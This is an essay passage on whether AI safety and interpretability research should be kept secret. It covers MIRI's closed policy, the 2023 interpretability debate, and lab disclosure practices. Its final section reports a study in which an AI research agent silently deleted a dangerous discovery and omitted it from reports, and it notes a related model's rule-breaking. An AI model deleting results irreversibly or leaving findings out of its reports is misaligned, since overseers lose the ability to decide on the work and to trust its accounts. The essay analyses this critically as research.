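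MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and couldn't predict where the answers would lead. It illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts upper and lower limits on the error in a calculation, which makes computers more reliable but no faster, so a similar insight would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to invent systems that can. A similar insight might look harmless for years before somebody used it to build more powerful AI.

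MIRI's other main reason was that openness slowed its staff down. Researchers said they avoided ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if somebody wanted to publish it. This is a good argument for having a private place to talk, but it relies on the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI didn't show that the closed sessions produced better ideas.

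MIRI also thought outsiders would lose little by not seeing its notes. It compared them to Michael Faraday's journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's ideas into equations. MIRI also thought that explaining half-formed ideas would take time away from improving them.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research that had most excited its leaders, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said it was scaling that research back. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the new directions had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). By the end of 2024, MIRI had moved from technical research to public communication and policy (MIRI, 2024).

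We can't tell how much secrecy contributed to this. The problem may have been too hard for anyone, and MIRI's leaders might have ignored outside critics even if MIRI had published more. But if a critic could have spotted the dead end in 2018, the secrecy policy prevented it. The policy also kept other researchers from learning much from the failure, so some of them may try the same ideas again. MIRI did still publish some theoretical work in 2020.

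### The 2023 argument over interpretability

Worried discussion of the H3 design on Twitter revived the question of secrecy in a field that published most of its work, and led Hobbhahn and Chan to consider whether interpretability research should stay public. They concluded that no general rule would fit, and that a deep insight into how neural networks work should go first to a small group of trusted people, while another example of a known mechanism could go to everyone. They also listed options between these extremes, from a private document to a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that five harmless publications don't show that a major one will be safe, because a few findings probably have most of the impact.

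Both sides argued from the fact that far more people work on making AI powerful than on understanding it. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* thought this made publication an easy choice, because a small field gains proportionally more from each shared result. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* drew the opposite conclusion, because the larger group would find more uses for whatever interpretability researchers published.

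Whether publishing gives safety research a lead depends on how much it speeds up safety and capability work. Suppose researchers in each field are 10 years from their goal. If publishing speeds up safety work by 10% and capability work by 0.1%, safety researchers reach their goal in about 9.1 years and powerful AI arrives in just under 10, so safety gains a lead of nearly 11 months. If publishing speeds up both by 10%, both goals are reached in about 9.1 years, so safety gains no lead and everyone has nearly 11 months less to prepare in other ways. The number of people in each field matters only through its effect on these speeds.

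A contributor who signed as Lucius thought safety and capabilities progress would speed up roughly together, because understanding a model well enough to make it safe means understanding it well enough to improve it. He called the research "all one tech tree". His standard for this understanding was being able to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand. Interpretability was nowhere near this, so he considered current work harmless but not much use for safety. He wanted researchers to agree on confidentiality rules before they had a breakthrough to protect.

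Soares favoured a large community that would share its findings freely among members, keep them from everyone else, and promise not to use them to make AI more powerful. This would preserve many of the benefits of openness, but it would require hundreds of people to keep secrets and, like other kinds of managed access, would probably favour insiders.

The best argument for openness is that interpretability researchers make mistakes they can't easily see. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. If the first two teams had kept their results private, each might have gone on believing its own answer. A safety team that relies on a wrong account of how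 a model works could approve a dangerous system.

Interpretability research also produces software, which tends to improve through use. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, the writer 1a3orn compares this software to early cars, which became good through thousands of small changes. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could and did look inside their models. This argument for openness is stronger for tools than for a single theoretical insight, which a few people could develop in private.

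People also disagreed about recruiting researchers. A mathematician in Melbourne argued that academics will publish something anyway, so it is better if they publish on interpretability than on making AI more powerful. Another commenter feared that a field seeking prestige from people who build powerful AI would drift towards whatever those people found useful. Both could be right about different researchers, since the mathematician was comparing a newcomer's work with what they did before, while the other commenter was worried about how the whole field would change.

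Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, cared more about which projects people choose than about how they publish them. He wrote that most research that would do direct harm if published is "probably just not worth doing", and Casper made a similar point. That is usually good advice, because a secret project takes up researchers' time and can still leak. But it doesn't help with Lucius's case, where the most useful safety research is also the most dangerous.

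### Who holds these views now

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full. But the leading laboratories now keep models for internal use that are stronger than any they release, so outside researchers may be studying outdated systems.

Several groups still act on the case for openness. Tice and colleagues released their models, their test questions and about 11 billion tokens of invented documents, including those about badly behaved AI. Lan and colleagues want shared standards that would let outsiders audit interpretability experiments. The AI Futures Project defends writing openly about how AI might go wrong. MIRI now focuses on warning the public. This is very different from its position in 2018, although a public warning needn't contain the technical insights MIRI once wanted to protect.

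The companies mostly publish some findings and withhold others. OpenAI published its disappointing results on training text because it hoped others would do more research, which also helps outsiders avoid a false conclusion. It was more guarded about GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave METR unusual access, including to the model's raw reasoning, but under a confidentiality agreement, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary. Readers still can't know whether OpenAI asked METR to remove anything or, if so, whether the reason was security or embarrassment.

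Internal models weaken one argument for publishing. A laboratory can apply public safety research to its internal models without telling anyone what it finds, so information flows mostly from public research to the laboratories. Internal models also make Soares's closed community harder to create. Its members would have to promise not to use the research to make AI more powerful, but the people with the strongest models to study work for companies that compete to make AI more powerful.

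Outside checks are more valuable when a company keeps its best model internal. If nobody else can examine the model, the company's mistakes may last as long as those about the botulinum toxin did. A reasonable compromise is to publish methods and negative results by default, keep some test questions private, and consult a few people before releasing an insight that would clearly help somebody build a stronger model. The choice is still hard for the few findings that are essential to both safety and capabilities.

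### When the researcher is an AI system

AI systems now do research, so they may have to decide what to do with a dangerous result before any person has seen it. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested how four models would handle this. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent, that it had made and verified a discovery, and that no human could find it in a lifetime. The model had to send a progress report to an organisation. It could send no other message, and such reports often leaked to the military.

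Each prompt listed one main finding and two or three routine ones from mathematics, biology or physics. The team tested eight main findings in each field, five of which were dual-use. In one case the model had supposedly proved a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The prompts didn't label any finding as dangerous or mention weapons or misuse, so the model had to recognise the problem for itself.

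OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes, it also deleted the result without mentioning it. In one such episode, it erased the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. Three newer models (OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) rarely deleted anything and always disclosed it when they did.

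If both percentages cover the same episodes, GPT-5.6 left the finding out of its report but did not delete it in about 36% of them. This is much easier to defend than deletion, because leaving out details is ordinary caution when a report is likely to leak, and somebody can still recover the result later. Szilard similarly kept his idea for a nuclear chain reaction out of circulation in 1934 by putting it in a secret patent.

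Kezin and colleagues gave the models an unusually hard choice. A model had no private way to reach anyone, so it could consult people only through the channel that leaked. The claim that no human could rediscover the result also made deletion look more effective than it usually would be. The models hadn't really done the research, and they may have suspected a test. The results therefore show how four models respond to one kind of story, but not how often an AI system in a real laboratory would destroy its work.

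They also don't show why GPT-5.6 deleted the file. The model may have been trying to prevent harm, but METR had found a closely related model unusually willing to break the rules of its tasks. An agent that ignores limits to get a better score might also ignore them when it disapproves of a result. The deletion is consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies.

Deleting the result silently is a failure to consult, even with good motives. The model could have written that it had a result it preferred not to describe, and asked for a secure way to discuss it. That would have created a small attention hazard, but it would have let people with more information decide. They might have known that the result was wrong or that defenders urgently needed it. If a fast factoring method exists, banks and governments have to replace their encryption before somebody else finds it.

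Deletion also gives weak protection if other AI systems can make the same discovery. Suppose ten copies of GPT-5.6 each found the factoring method, and each independently had a 93% chance of leaving it out of its report. The chance that all ten would leave it out is only 48%, so the finding would probably get out anyway, and most of the copies would have given their own organisations no warning that it existed.

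A laboratory can make this less likely by instructing its agents in advance. It could give them a private channel to a named person and tell them to restrict access to worrying results, leave the details out of routine reports and never erase the only copy. An agent that found the order-screening flaw would then tell that person, who could warn the vendor. If the agent deleted its notes without telling anyone, the flaw would remain and nobody would know to look for it.
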